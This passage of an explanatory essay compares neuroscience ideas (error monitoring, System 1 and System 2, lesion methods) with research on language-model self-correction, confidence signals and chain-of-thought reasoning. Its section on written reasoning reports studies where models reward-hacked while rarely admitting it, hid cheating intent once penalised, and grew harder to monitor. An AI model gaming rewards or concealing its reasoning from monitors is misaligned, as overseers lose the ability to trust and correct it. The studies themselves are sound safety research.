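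The method itself is clear and sensible. The model writes one step per paragraph, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. Suppose it has to find the price of an 80-dollar coat after a 25 per cent discount and then 10 per cent tax:

1. The discount is 25 per cent of 80, or 20 dollars.
2. The reduced price is 80 − 20 = 60 dollars.
3. The tax is 10 per cent of 80, or 8 dollars.
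4. The total is 60 + 8 = 68 dollars.

The loop starts with verification, which decides whether the final answer is right. If it is wrong, the model looks for the first faulty step, which here is step 3. The program then backtracks by deleting that step and everything after it, and the model writes a new continuation from step 2. This time it may calculate 6 dollars of tax and reach 66. If the model had picked step 4 instead, the mistaken tax would have stayed in the text and probably made the next answer wrong too. The loop repeats until the answer passes verification, the model finds no faulty step, or the attempts run out.

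Samanta and colleagues tested eight models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, on six sets of questions in mathematics, science and common sense. They first used an oracle verifier, which checks each answer against the correct one, and the method improved results by 15 to 31 per cent, depending on the model. An oracle favours the method because it also stops the loop as soon as an attempt succeeds, and on multiple-choice questions even lucky guesses would raise the score.

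The comparison with unstructured reasoning is more informative because both methods had the oracle. The unstructured method started from the same text, but joined the steps together and asked the model to quote the faulty passage instead of giving a step number. Thought-ICS corrected 34 per cent more of the wrong solutions. To see why, the researchers had three Claude models judge where the first error lay. In the structured version, between 36 and 90 per cent of the tested models' choices led to a restart from error-free text, compared with 17 to 67 per cent in the unstructured version. Restarts from error-free text succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarts that kept an error, though part of that difference may arise because errors are easier to find in easier problems.

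The two methods began with the same reasoning, so a simpler explanation than one about the brain is that numbered steps make it easier to say where a mistake is, as line numbers do in code. Samanta and colleagues also describe their loop as a depth-first search, a standard computer science technique that follows one path and backs up when it fails. The experiments show that the structure is useful, but none tests the claim about the anterior cingulate cortex.

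### When the model has to verify itself

Without an oracle, a model has to detect its own wrong answers, and this was the bottleneck. Across all checks, the models flagged 75.7 per cent of incorrect answers and accepted 74.9 per cent of correct ones. Over the whole process, Thought-ICS corrected 10.8 per cent of the initially incorrect answers and changed 3.9 per cent of the initially correct answers to incorrect ones.

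Whether self-correction improves accuracy depends on how accurate the model is initially. If 60 of 100 answers are initially right, the method corrects about 4.3 wrong answers and makes about 2.3 right ones wrong. If 80 are initially right, it corrects about 2.2 and makes about 3.1 wrong. At these rates, which would vary from model to model, self-correction lowers accuracy once initial accuracy exceeds about 73 per cent.

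The checks also got worse as the loop went on, with the models becoming increasingly likely to reject the correct answers still in the loop. Accepted answers leave the loop, so these were answers the model had already wrongly rejected or had only just reached. Samanta and colleagues got better results by having the model write questions about its own solution, answer them without looking at the solution, and pass its criticisms on to the later stages. For the two models that improved most, both from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, passing the criticisms on nearly doubled the improvement. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, this version matched or beat two earlier methods that rewrite the whole answer.

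### A theory of confidence, tested inside a model

The planner and Thought-ICS are procedures built around an idea from neuroscience. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) instead used a theory from neuroscience to predict what they would find inside existing models.

Stephen Fleming and Nathaniel Daw published the theory, which concerns how people judge their own decisions, in 2017. Daw also co-wrote the new study. In a first-order system, the same evidence determines both the choice and the confidence in it. If the evidence favours one option over another by 0.6 to 0.4, the system picks that option with 60 per cent confidence. It can never rate its choice as probably wrong, because the same evidence would have led it to choose the other option. A second-order system evaluates its choice using a partly separate signal, so it can detect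 a mistake if that signal gives the chosen option only 0.3.

A language model's first-order signal is the probability it assigned to the words of its answer. Kumaran and colleagues compare the second-order signal to recognition memory. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may say "Sydney", then hear the word and realise it's wrong.

The argument against first-order systems is weaker for trivia questions than for choices between two options. If a model's most likely answer has a probability of 0.3 and the rest is spread over many others, that probability is enough to infer that the answer is probably wrong. Word probabilities were slightly better than the model's stated confidence at predicting which answers were correct, so the case for a second signal has to rest on other evidence.

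In the main experiment, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it answer again. It got 75.5 per cent right the first time and 79.2 per cent the second. When checking, it accepted 98 per cent of its correct answers but also 68 per cent of its wrong ones.

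The researchers looked for the second signal in the network's activity at the line break immediately after the answer, when the network has processed the question and answer but not the request to check them. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activity, and scored it by how often it ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

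| What the researchers predicted | Best prediction from outputs and known correctness | Probe on the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would accept its answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer would be correct, after an error | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The middle row is the best evidence for a second-order signal. Among wrong answers, word probabilities predicted which ones the model would reject no better than chance, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.737 and the probe scored much higher. The score in the last row, 0.614, is not far above chance. The equivalent score for a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, was 0.774.

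A probe shows only that information is present, so the researchers also intervened. Replacing the representation of the answer with an average over other answers nearly abolished the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A standard measure of that ability, d′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no ability. Restoring the original activity at the line break in a single layer raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74 per cent of the loss. Restoring the activity at two later positions had no effect, even though probes could read the information there.

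Removing the signal at the line break alone also had no effect. Removing the activity at the last word of the answer greatly impaired error detection in earlier layers, and in some middle layers removing both impaired it more. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only the last word's activity removed and 0.31 with both removed. The two positions seem to carry overlapping copies of the signal, so the line break can support error detection but isn't necessary for it.

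The borrowed theory was useful here because researchers could use it to predict where a simple account would fail and to decide what to measure. The grade is "same function", with some evidence for one broad feature of the algorithm, which is that evaluation uses information that the choice didn't use. In Fleming and Daw's theory, the system also combines this separate signal with its own action to infer how likely the action is to be right. The experiments don't test whether Gemma does this calculation, and neither the theory nor the results imply that any layer of the network plays the role of the anterior cingulate cortex.

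The signal also may not be specific to the model's own errors. Gemma could reject wrong answers that the researchers presented as somebody else's, and did so more readily when the answers were less plausible. The network may be evaluating any answer it reads rather than detecting its own mistakes as it makes them.

### Failing to notice errors while writing

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether models notice errors in the middle of a longer solution. Four open models with up to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they had to state their confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but couldn't see the confidence ratings, located the first mistake in each faulty solution, giving 2,017 errors to study.

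The models' confidence barely changed at these errors. At the first faulty step, average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1 and 99.9 per cent. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7 per cent of the errors for Llama 3.1 8B, and at no more than 1.6 per cent for the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished sound steps from faulty ones little or no better than chance, with scores between 0.500 and 0.561.

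The models did respond to doubt when someone else inserted it. Theron cut solutions off just after the first faulty step, replaced the confidence ratings there with either 95 or 10 per cent, and let the models continue. Theron also ran the test on correct steps to measure the harm from false alarms. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer when the models received no extra instruction to reconsider.

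| Model | Faulty step, rated 95% | Faulty step, rated 10% | Correct step, rated 95% | Correct step, rated 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

An outside monitor that inserts doubt therefore helps only if enough of its alarms are genuine. The minimum share is

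$$\frac{\text{loss on correct steps}}{\text{gain on faulty steps} + \text{loss on correct steps}}$$

For Llama this is 13.0 / (10.2 + 13.0), so at least 56 per cent of the alarms must be genuine. The minimum is 36 per cent for Qwen and 67 per cent for Mistral.

Theron's result doesn't contradict Kumaran and colleagues' findings, because the studies measured different things. Kumaran and colleagues read a network's internal activity after a short factual answer, while Theron recorded what models wrote about their confidence during a calculation. Kumaran and colleagues had already found that stated confidence leaves out much of what the internal signal contains. A useful next experiment would train a probe on the activity at the end of each mathematical step and test whether its output changes at the first error. This would show whether a model has an internal error signal that its stated confidence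 leaves out, or no such signal as it writes.

The human brain can also register a mistake that the person doesn't notice. In 2001 Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found that the error-related negativity was about the same size whether or not people noticed their mistakes, while a later brain wave appeared mainly when they did. Other studies have since found that awareness affects the error-related negativity too. People can also be better at noticing other people's errors than their own. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* describes patients who monitor their own speech poorly but can still monitor other people's. It proposes that during speech the anterior cingulate cortex detects when several words become active at once. These parallels in behaviour make it less surprising that a system could contain an error signal and fail to report it.

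The models in these two studies are far behind the best current systems, so the rates may not apply to those systems. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length often stop and backtrack without prompting. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that such models have learned to act on the internal signal partway through their reasoning, but didn't test this.

### What a component called a monitor can miss

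The planner's Monitor checks only proposed moves, and only for violations of the rules in its instructions. The word "monitor" suggests a broader function: watching continuously and raising an alarm whenever anything goes wrong. Webb and colleagues examined the six puzzles that the planner failed in one run. In all six, it made moves that brought it no closer to its goal, and in five it returned to a position it had already visited. All of these moves were legal, so the Monitor correctly allowed them.

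In a Microsoft talk with the same title as the journal article, Easterbrook and Momennejad present the planner as a way to improve accuracy, reliability and "potentially safety". The talk contrasts the planner's 0 per cent rate of invalid moves with "up to 31% hallucination" for other methods. In the published ablation, 31 per cent is the rate for the planner without its Monitor. GPT-4 alone reached 50 per cent on harder four-number puzzles, so the talk understates the Monitor's benefit. But avoiding invalid moves is a narrow kind of safety, because an AI agent with permission to delete files can delete the only copy of something important without breaking any rule.

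A monitor's approval can also be less reliable than it seems. When Gemma checked its own trivia answers, it accepted about 91 per cent of them, and roughly 18 per cent of those were wrong, compared with 24.5 per cent without the check. Someone who knew only that an "error monitor" had approved every answer would probably guess an error rate much lower than 18 per cent.

A model that checks its own work may also repeat its mistakes. If it misunderstands a rule when choosing a move, it may misunderstand the rule again when checking that move. The planner's perfect record on two short rules is little evidence about this risk, because those rules were hard to misunderstand.

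"Rule checker" would be a better name for the planner's component because it would prompt people to ask which rules it checks, though there is no good evidence that the current name has led anyone to rely on a weak safeguard. Before relying on such a component for safety, developers would need to measure how often it misses harmful actions that its instructions don't mention. The Tower of Hanoi can't be used to measure this because it has no such actions.

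## System 1 and System 2

"System 1" and "System 2" are psychology's terms for fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Neuroscientists have never agreed on a mechanism for either, whereas they have linked error monitoring to a brain region and an electrical signal. In machine learning, "System 2" now usually refers to a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The label makes it easy to assume that the written text is the model's deliberation. Developers who read that text to check a model's behaviour need to know how far this assumption holds.

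### Two kinds of thinking

A bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together, and the bat costs 1 dollar more than the ball. Many people immediately think that the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost 1.10 dollars and the pair 1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars,

$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$$

and $x$ is 0.05, or 5 cents. Dual-process theory explains the mistake by saying that an automatic process supplies "10 cents", and that people reach 5 cents only if they stop and think.

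The modern theory began with a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other". The answer is A and 7, since an A behind the 7 would break the rule. About 10 per cent of people get this right. Most choose A alone, or A and 3, the cards named in the rule.

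In 1975 Wason and Jonathan Evans also tried the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is not a 3 on the other". A and 3 were the right cards under this rule, and most people chose them. They gave sound logical reasons for this choice, but they also gave logical-sounding reasons for the wrong choice under the original rule. Wason and Evans suggested that one process had picked the cards and another had produced the reasons.

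Steven Sloman argued in 1996 that people have an associative system and a rule-based system that run in parallel. In 1999 Keith Stanovich introduced "System 1" and "System 2" as neutral labels for the pairs of processes in about a dozen such theories, and developed the idea with Richard West. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) made the labels famous. In Stanovich's and Kahneman's versions, System 1 produces a default response, which System 2 sometimes corrects.

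In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, people judged whether conclusions followed from premises. They accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Some of the best evidence for distinguishing System 1 from System 2 comes from making deliberation harder in tasks like this. When experimenters rush people or make them hold something in memory, belief influences their answers more and logic less. Evans and Stanovich point out in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013) that if these demands only made the task harder, people should guess more, which would weaken both influences.

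### Do the properties go together?

Textbook lists describe System 1 as fast, effortless, unconscious, parallel and associative, and System 2 as slow, effortful, conscious, serial and rule-based. Keren and Schul (2009), in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, doubted that these properties reliably occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued that six either-or properties can combine in 64 (2⁶) ways, but only two of those combinations should occur if there were just two systems.

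In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh similarly objected that four properties often credited to System 1 don't always occur together: efficient, unintentional, uncontrollable and unconscious. A skilled typist's keystrokes, for instance, take little effort, but the typist intends them and can stop at any time.

Evans and Stanovich agree that the properties don't always occur together. They reply that most of them were only ever typical, and that one defining difference is enough to distinguish two kinds of process. On their account, Type 2 processing requires working memory, the small store in which people hold information while using it, and supports hypothetical thinking, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. Type 1 processes run automatically when something triggers them. In *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (2018), Pennycook,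 De Neys and colleagues replied similarly to Melnikoff and Bargh that contemporary theorists had already rejected the strict version, in which the properties always occur together. Melnikoff and Bargh stood by their criticism in *The Insidious Number Two* (2018).

The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory much less useful to engineers. If speed and effort are only typical properties, a machine's slowness doesn't show that it has a System 2. Evans and Stanovich have themselves stopped using the "System" labels, because "System 1" covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to well-practised skills.

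Even working memory may not distinguish System 1 from System 2. In *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, Conway-Smith and West (2023) tried to locate both systems in an outline that many computer models of the mind share. In that outline, fast automatic rules also respond to the contents of working memory, so intuition needs working memory too. Conway-Smith and West concluded that the supposed differences between the systems form a spectrum.

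De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, disputes another assumption, that intuition can't produce some answers. In the experiments he reviews, people first answer under time pressure, often while holding something else in memory, and then answer again without a time limit. Most people who end up with 5 cents for the ball had already said 5 cents the first time. One large study of a wide range of such puzzles found that preventing deliberation lowered accuracy only from 62 to 52 per cent. De Neys concedes that no time limit can rule out brief deliberation.

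He also identifies a logical problem. If System 2 is activated when its answer conflicts with System 1's, it must already have produced an answer, so something must have activated it earlier. Running both systems all the time would avoid this problem but waste the effort that intuition is supposed to save.

### Looking for the systems in the brain

Evans and Stanovich cite brain scans in which the anterior cingulate cortex responds to a conflict between belief and logic, and parts of the right prefrontal cortex become active when people override belief. Gronchi, Gavazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-Process Theory of Thought and Inhibitory Control*, tried to combine the results of such studies. They could use 12 of the 69 candidate studies, with a total of 320 participants. Too few studies had measured fast and slow thinking separately, so the analysis could show only which areas dual-process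 tasks involve in general. These included the anterior cingulate cortex and an area in the left frontal lobe, but not the matching area on the right, which several earlier studies had emphasised. Gronchi and colleagues say the field has no consensus on which areas belong to which system. Türkoğlu and Demir (2026), in *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, conclude from a broader review that the evidence favours interacting brain networks over two separate neural systems.

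Neuroscience does have a better specified division with a similar shape. In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan distinguished model-free control, which relies on stored values learned from past rewards, from model-based control, which predicts what each action will lead to. For a rat that presses a lever for food, the model-based value is

$$Q(\text{press}) = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) \times \text{value of food}$$

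Suppose pressing produces food 80 per cent of the time and food is worth 1. After training, both methods give pressing a value of 0.8. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for example by pairing it with illness, and tests the rat without delivering any food. The model-based value falls at once to 0.8 × 0 = 0, while the stored value stays at 0.8 until the rat presses and finds the result disappointing. Moderately trained rats press less in this test, but heavily trained rats tend to keep pressing. Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain follows whichever method is currently less uncertain, and linked planning to the prefrontal cortex and habit to part of the striatum. In support of this, rats with damage to that part of the striatum respond to the food's new value even after heavy training.

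The two methods aren't perfectly separated. In 2011, Daw and colleagues found that prediction error signals in the human striatum reflected both. Still, the theory provides equations and brain regions that a machine learning researcher could test for a match.

Papers on language models sometimes treat this theory of planning and habit as the same thing as System 1 and System 2. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025), for instance, cites Daw and colleagues' 2005 paper for the general idea of fast and slow thinking. But planning in Daw's sense doesn't require words, since rats do it, and it isn't the same as writing out reasoning. A language model that reads in its prompt that a food is now poisonous may advise against it in the first word of its answer, before writing out any reasoning. Someone who was planning would also respond to the new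 information this way, while someone acting from habit would not.

### "System 2" as a label for methods

In a lecture at NeurIPS in December 2019, Yoshua Bengio called for a move "from System 1 deep learning to System 2 deep learning". He thought that existing networks mostly did what people do intuitively, such as recognising objects. He wanted networks that would handle a few variables at a time and combine reusable pieces of knowledge about causes, so that they would cope better with unfamiliar situations. He was proposing a research programme and did not claim that any existing network had a System 2.

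Later papers used the label "System 2" for methods that simply make a language model do more computation before it answers. System 2 Attention, which Jason Weston and Sainbayar Sukhbaatar introduced in 2023, earns the label by running the model twice, first to rewrite the question without irrelevant material or opinions, and then to answer the rewritten version. On factual questions with misleading opinions added, the method raised accuracy from 62.8 to 80.3 per cent.

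Weston and others then tried to train models to give the improved answers directly, which they called distilling System 2 into System 1. This worked for System 2 Attention but not for chains of thought on mathematics problems. Such distillation resembles the way people's skills become automatic with practice, which Evans and Stanovich count as a move to Type 1 processing.

The label became much more common with reasoning models, which are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1-Zero mainly by rewarding correct final answers. During training, the model's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and its responses grew to thousands of tokens although DeepSeek had set no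 target length. A 2025 survey of such models by Zhong-Zhi Li and colleagues was titled *From System 1 to System 2*.

But researchers disagree about which system a language model resembles. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) says that on the surface such models are "System 1 thinkers", because they produce each word automatically in a single pass through the network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), written for engineers, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines", because they produce text one token after another, and keeps "System 1" for smaller models that output a decision directly. Both descriptions are based on the same process, in which the network runs once for each token, so the labels give little information about the mechanism.

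### The same network, more tokens

A reasoning model uses the same network for the first token of its chain of thought as for the last token of its answer. Some models activate only part of the network for each token, but none of those parts is a separate system for deliberation. What changes is the number of tokens. Leaving aside attention, a model with $N$ parameters needs roughly

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times N \times \text{tokens written}$$

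A model with 8 billion parameters does about 80 billion operations to write a 5-token answer. If it writes 2,000 tokens, it does 32 trillion, or 400 times as many.

Writing also allows longer sequences of dependent steps. A network with 32 layers can take at most 32 steps in a row before it writes its first token. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so later tokens can build on earlier results. Writing 2,000 tokens therefore allows up to 64,000 steps in a row.

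Jang and colleagues partly separated these two benefits by inserting meaningless characters, such as full stops, into the prompt just before the model had to answer. The network processes these characters in parallel with the rest of the prompt, so they allow more computation but add no sequential steps. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained up to 12.4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions. Larger models gained much less, and nearly all of them fell to roughly chance accuracy with more than about 1,000 added characters. More parallel computation alone can therefore improve answers, but it probably explains little of what large models gain from chains of thought.

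| Property often given to System 2 | Does a reasoning model have it? |
|---|---|
| Slow and serial | Yes, since each new token depends on the earlier ones |
| Relies on a small working memory | Only partly, since the text holds intermediate results but can run to many thousands of tokens |
| Supports hypothetical thinking | Yes, as a function, since the model can write down a supposition, follow it up and drop it |
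| Differs in kind from System 1 | No, since the same network produces every token |
| Corrects automatic answers | Sometimes, though a chain of thought can also defend an answer the model already favoured |
| Conscious | Unknown, and a chain of thought can't settle it |

This supports the label "same function", if the function is solving hard problems by working through intermediate results. Nobody can yet justify the label "same algorithm", because psychologists haven't agreed on the steps of System 2.

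One psychological account would make the match closer. Türkoğlu and Demir describe a view on which Type 2 processing is the repeated, conscious use of Type 1 mechanisms, in which people mentally rehearse actions and react to the imagined results. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* makes a similar proposal in its title. If this account is right, using one network repeatedly doesn't count against the comparison and might even be the best reason to make it. But this is one of several accounts, and even if people and machine learning systems both reason in a loop, the steps inside it may not correspond.

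### Three experiments on models

Hagendorff and colleagues tested OpenAI's models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 new puzzles based on the bat-and-ball problem and two similar ones, and compared the models with 455 people. The smallest models mostly gave irrelevant or confused answers. Larger ones began to make the mistake the puzzles are designed to elicit, but later models almost never made it.

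| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The two ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning, so they seemed to have acquired something like System 2. To check, the researchers told GPT-3 to use algebra and told the ChatGPT models to give only a short answer. GPT-3's share of correct answers rose to 28 per cent, and its intuitive mistakes fell to 29 per cent. But ChatGPT-4 still got 88 per cent right without writing any reasoning, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before.

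Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that these models have well-developed intuition, though a simpler description is that they had learned the pattern. In the bat-and-ball puzzles, subtracting the price difference from the total and halving the result always gives the answer. GPT-3 solved none of these at first, but about 78 per cent after being given 30 solved examples. Either way, the result resembles what De Neys reports about people, that good solvers often don't need to deliberate. It also shows that one can't tell from a correct answer, or from the reasoning printed above it, whether the model needed the reasoning.

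In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer either answers based on mental shortcuts or more careful ones. They used 2,000 questions, mostly written with GPT-4o, each with one answer of each kind. Training on the careful answers raised Llama's accuracy on a set of addition and subtraction problems from 82.5 per cent to about 90. Training on the shortcut answers raised its accuracy on common-sense questions by at most 1.4 percentage points. When the training data mixed the two styles in different proportions, accuracy moved smoothly from one extreme to the other.

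The team had edited the two kinds of training answer to almost the same average length, 82 and 84 tokens. This was good practice, because otherwise the models might just have learned to write more, but it also means that the "System 1" examples were no faster than the "System 2" ones and differed from them mainly in content and tone. Evans and Stanovich distinguish types of processing from thinking styles, which vary continuously within Type 2, so the smooth transition also suggests that what Ziabari and colleagues trained is much more like a style. Their abstract mentions a "mechanistic analysis", but that analysis measures how probable the models' words were, how often the models hedged and how early they committed to an answer, which are all properties of the output and not of the network's internal workings.

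Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) draw the comparison more carefully in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They had 3,600 AI agents, built on six recent models, buy groceries in a simulated online shop, with reasoning either switched off or set to high. The shop sometimes nudged agents towards one of two products by preselecting it or labelling it as having the highest customer satisfaction. Dual-process theory suggests that preselection influences people automatically, while other people's choices influence them when they think about those choices. The team therefore predicted that reasoning would weaken the effect of preselection and strengthen that of the satisfaction label.

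| Nudge | Chose the nudged product, no reasoning | Chose it, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 49% |
| Preselected | 92% | 86% |
| Highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both predictions held, though the differences were small and the second was close to the maximum. The weaker effect of preselection appeared mainly in the larger models, and the stronger effect of the label mainly in the smaller ones. Satisfaction ratings are also useful to shoppers, so choosing the better-rated product may just be sensible. Halimeh and colleagues describe the parallel with human thinking as "functional rather than mechanistic", and the study supports the functional part. The study also gives developers a reason not to assume that a model that reasons more is harder to influence.

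### Is the written reasoning the deliberation?

If a chain of thought were the model's deliberation, a developer could read it to learn why the model gave an answer. Researchers had earlier asked whether attention weights faithfully explain a model's output. The same question applies to a chain of thought, which is more persuasive than attention weights because it reads like a person explaining a decision.

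Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the faithfulness of chains of thought in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model changed its answer to the option in the hint, the hint had probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is the percentage of these chains that did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 25 per cent and DeepSeek's R1 averaged 39 per cent, and both scored lower on harder questions. Chains that left out the hint also tended to be longer than chains that mentioned it.

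Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings that allowed reward hacking. The models learned to hack the reward in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hack in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though much less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models questions such as whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped. Models sometimes answered yes to both and argued for each answer. By the team's measure, GPT-4o-mini rationalised in this way on 13 per cent of question pairs, R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 0.04 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. These rates are not comparable with those of Chen and colleagues, who looked only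 at cases where a hint had changed the answer.

People's explanations of their own reasoning aren't reliable either. Wason and Evans's volunteers gave logical reasons for choices that probably came from matching cards to the words in the rule, and Evans and Stanovich know of no case in which someone named such a bias as the reason for a wrong answer. Even if the comparison with System 2 were accurate, it wouldn't justify trusting a chain of thought as an account of how a model reached its answer.

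Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues go further in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objecting to calling the text a model writes before its answer "thoughts" at all. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so the text before it need not be correct or mean to the model what it means to a reader. A model may write "wait" or "aha" because such words appeared in its training data or happened to precede correct answers. They prefer "intermediate tokens" and worry that terms like "thoughts" give people unjustified confidence in the answers.

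Their strongest evidence comes from small transformers that Kaya Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained to solve mazes. Each training example contained a written record of the search for a solution, followed by the solution. The trained models often produced correct solutions after invalid records. The researchers then trained other models on examples that paired each solution with a record from a different maze. These models did about as well, and on some unfamiliar kinds of maze they did better.

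This shows that intermediate text can help a model without describing how it found the answer. The content may still matter in large language models, which learn from text that people wrote to be understood. In a 2023 test by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, replacing a large model's chains of thought with rows of dots removed the benefit, so the content mattered there, even if it didn't fully describe what caused the answers.

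### Why developers still read it

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for oversight. In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished two roles for it. Sometimes the text only justifies an answer that the model could have given anyway, and then it can easily leave out the real reason. But if a task is too hard for the model to do without writing down intermediate results, the important steps have to appear in the text. The hints in Chen and colleagues' main test required almost no working out. When the evaluator METR ran a similar test with hints that models could use only after some calculation, the chains of thought nearly always showed that the models had used the hints.

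In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that on programming tasks, a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught 95 per cent of its attempts to cheat, compared with 60 per cent for a monitor that saw only its actions. But when they penalised the model during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it kept cheating and its reasoning revealed this less often. Later that year, researchers from several leading laboratories described chain-of-thought monitoring as a "new and fragile opportunity" and urged developers to track whether it still worked.

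The case for monitoring therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and by late 2026 that amount was growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. It added that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the reasoning. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that the ability to reason without writing closely follows improvements in pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. Developers have strong reasons to keep improving pretraining, so they may weaken this form of oversight unintentionally.

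The System 1 and System 2 labels are a poor guide to this change. They helped popularise the useful idea of giving models more computation for harder problems. But the popular version of the theory ties difficult reasoning to slow, explicit thought, which implies that a model has done nothing complicated if it writes nothing. De Neys's experiments suggest that tying the two together is wrong even for people. Developers can test how much a language model can do without writing out its reasoning by giving it problems of increasing difficulty, allowing it to write only the answer, and recording where it starts to fail. On problems below that level of difficulty, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was harmless.

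## Neurons, circuits and lesions in interpretability research

As language models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, developers have more reason to look inside the network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding its parts and working out how they interact, as neuroscientists do with a brain. They have borrowed methods as well as vocabulary from neuroscience.

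### Studying a network like a brain

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the field's best-known programme. They proposed studying single neurons, and even single weights, as closely as biologists study cells. They made three claims, which they called speculative: networks consist of features that people can understand, such as "curved edge" or "dog's head"; weights connect these features into circuits that people can also understand; and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They had only anecdotal evidence for the third claim.

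One of Olah and colleagues' main examples was a family of neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies photographs. Each neuron seemed to detect curved edges at a particular angle. To check, they used classic methods from visual neuroscience. They collected the photographs that activated each neuron most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated images to see whether the neuron for the next angle responded instead.

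They then read the algorithm from the connections, which neuroscientists can rarely do. A 5-by-5 grid of weights links an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one. The positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects pieces of curve all along the right path. Earlier detectors for the opposite angle inhibit it. As a final check, the team set all the weights by hand according to this explanation, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

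| In a brain | In a network | Advantage of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Record from cells to see what excites them | Record a unit's activity on many inputs | Researchers can record every unit at once |
| Trace connections under a microscope | Read the weights | Researchers have every weight exactly |
| Damage or silence a region | Ablate a unit by setting its activity to zero or to its average | Researchers can undo the damage and repeat the experiment exactly |
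| Stimulate cells with current or light | Add to the activity of chosen units, known as steering | Researchers can add any amount anywhere |

None of these methods requires a network to resemble a brain. A mechanic can also remove part of a car engine to see what stops working. So the methods don't need a grade of fit, and success with one of them doesn't show that networks and brains share a mechanism.

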